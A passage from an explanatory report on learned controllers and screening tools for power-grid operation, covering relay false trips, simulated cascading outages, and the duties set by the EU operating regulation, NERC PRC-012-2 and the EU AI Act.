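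A 380 kV line has about 219 kV between each conductor and the ground, so at 2,000 A the ratio of voltage to current is 110 ohms. If the current rises to 3,000 A and the voltage falls by 10%, the ratio drops to 66 ohms, and a simple relay set to trip below 70 ohms disconnects the line even though it has no fault. Actual relays also measure the angle between voltage and current, which makes this mistake less likely but does not rule it out. Such trips helped spread the blackout of August 2003 in the United States and Canada.

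A screen should use the relay settings and simulate what happens after each trip. In the three-path example, losing L4 loads L2 to 107% of its limit. If L2's relay trips at 105%, L1 has to carry all 300 MW, or 188% of its limit. If the relay trips at 130%, L2 stays in service and operators may have several minutes to reduce the flow. The screen should never treat relay protection as a reason to accept an action.

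### Legal duties

The EU's 2017 operating regulation covers remedial actions however operators choose them. Operators must prefer actions that are effective and economically efficient. They must also consider the risks, including that the action fails, that switching causes a short circuit, or that a change in a power plant's output causes an outage. If an action affects other grid operators, all the operators involved must assess its impact together. Operators do not have to meet the N-1 criterion during a switching sequence or while they prepare and carry out a remedial action, so a screen may allow a short period without N-1 security.

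The regulation also has rules for special protection schemes, which respond to disturbances automatically. The operator must assess the effects of a malfunction, make the scheme about as reliable as the main protection equipment, and coordinate its settings with affected neighbours. A learned controller that operates breakers during disturbances would probably have to follow these rules.

In North America, the NERC standard PRC-012-2, which took effect in January 2021, covers remedial action schemes. These detect predetermined conditions and respond automatically, as the El Centro scheme did. The main duties are:

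- **Before use:** the owner sends the design to the regional reliability coordinator, which normally has four months to review it. The owner must resolve any reliability problems and obtain approval.
- **At least every five years:** planners check that the scheme still does its job and does not interact harmfully with other schemes or protection equipment. They also study what would happen if it failed or operated by mistake.
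- **After it operates, or fails to operate when needed:** the owner analyses the event, normally within 120 days.
- **At least every six years:** the owner tests the scheme, or every 12 years if its possible impact is limited.

A check for harmful interactions could have revealed in advance that the El Centro scheme might trigger the separation of San Diego. The standard, PRC-012-2, would be awkward for a controller that keeps learning, such as the cooling model that Luo and colleagues retrained every day. It requires a new review whenever a scheme's logic changes, unless the change only corrects an error, so a learned scheme would in practice have to stay fixed between reviews. The standard does not cover software that only makes recommendations, because a person carries out the action.

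The EU AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended as safety components in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Its recitals describe these components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but are not needed for the infrastructure to function, such as systems that monitor water pressure. A learned screen that stops dangerous switching actions would probably qualify. It is less clear whether a controller that only saves energy would, and a conventional power-flow program with human-written rules is probably not an AI system under the Act.

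Under the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation, build in automatic logging and test for accuracy and robustness. They must also design the system so that people can understand its limitations, override it and stop it. The Act mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. It does not require a person to approve every action on a power grid or water network, so a fast automatic controller can comply if people supervise it effectively.

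These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and the other uses listed in the same annex. Systems in service by then generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly.
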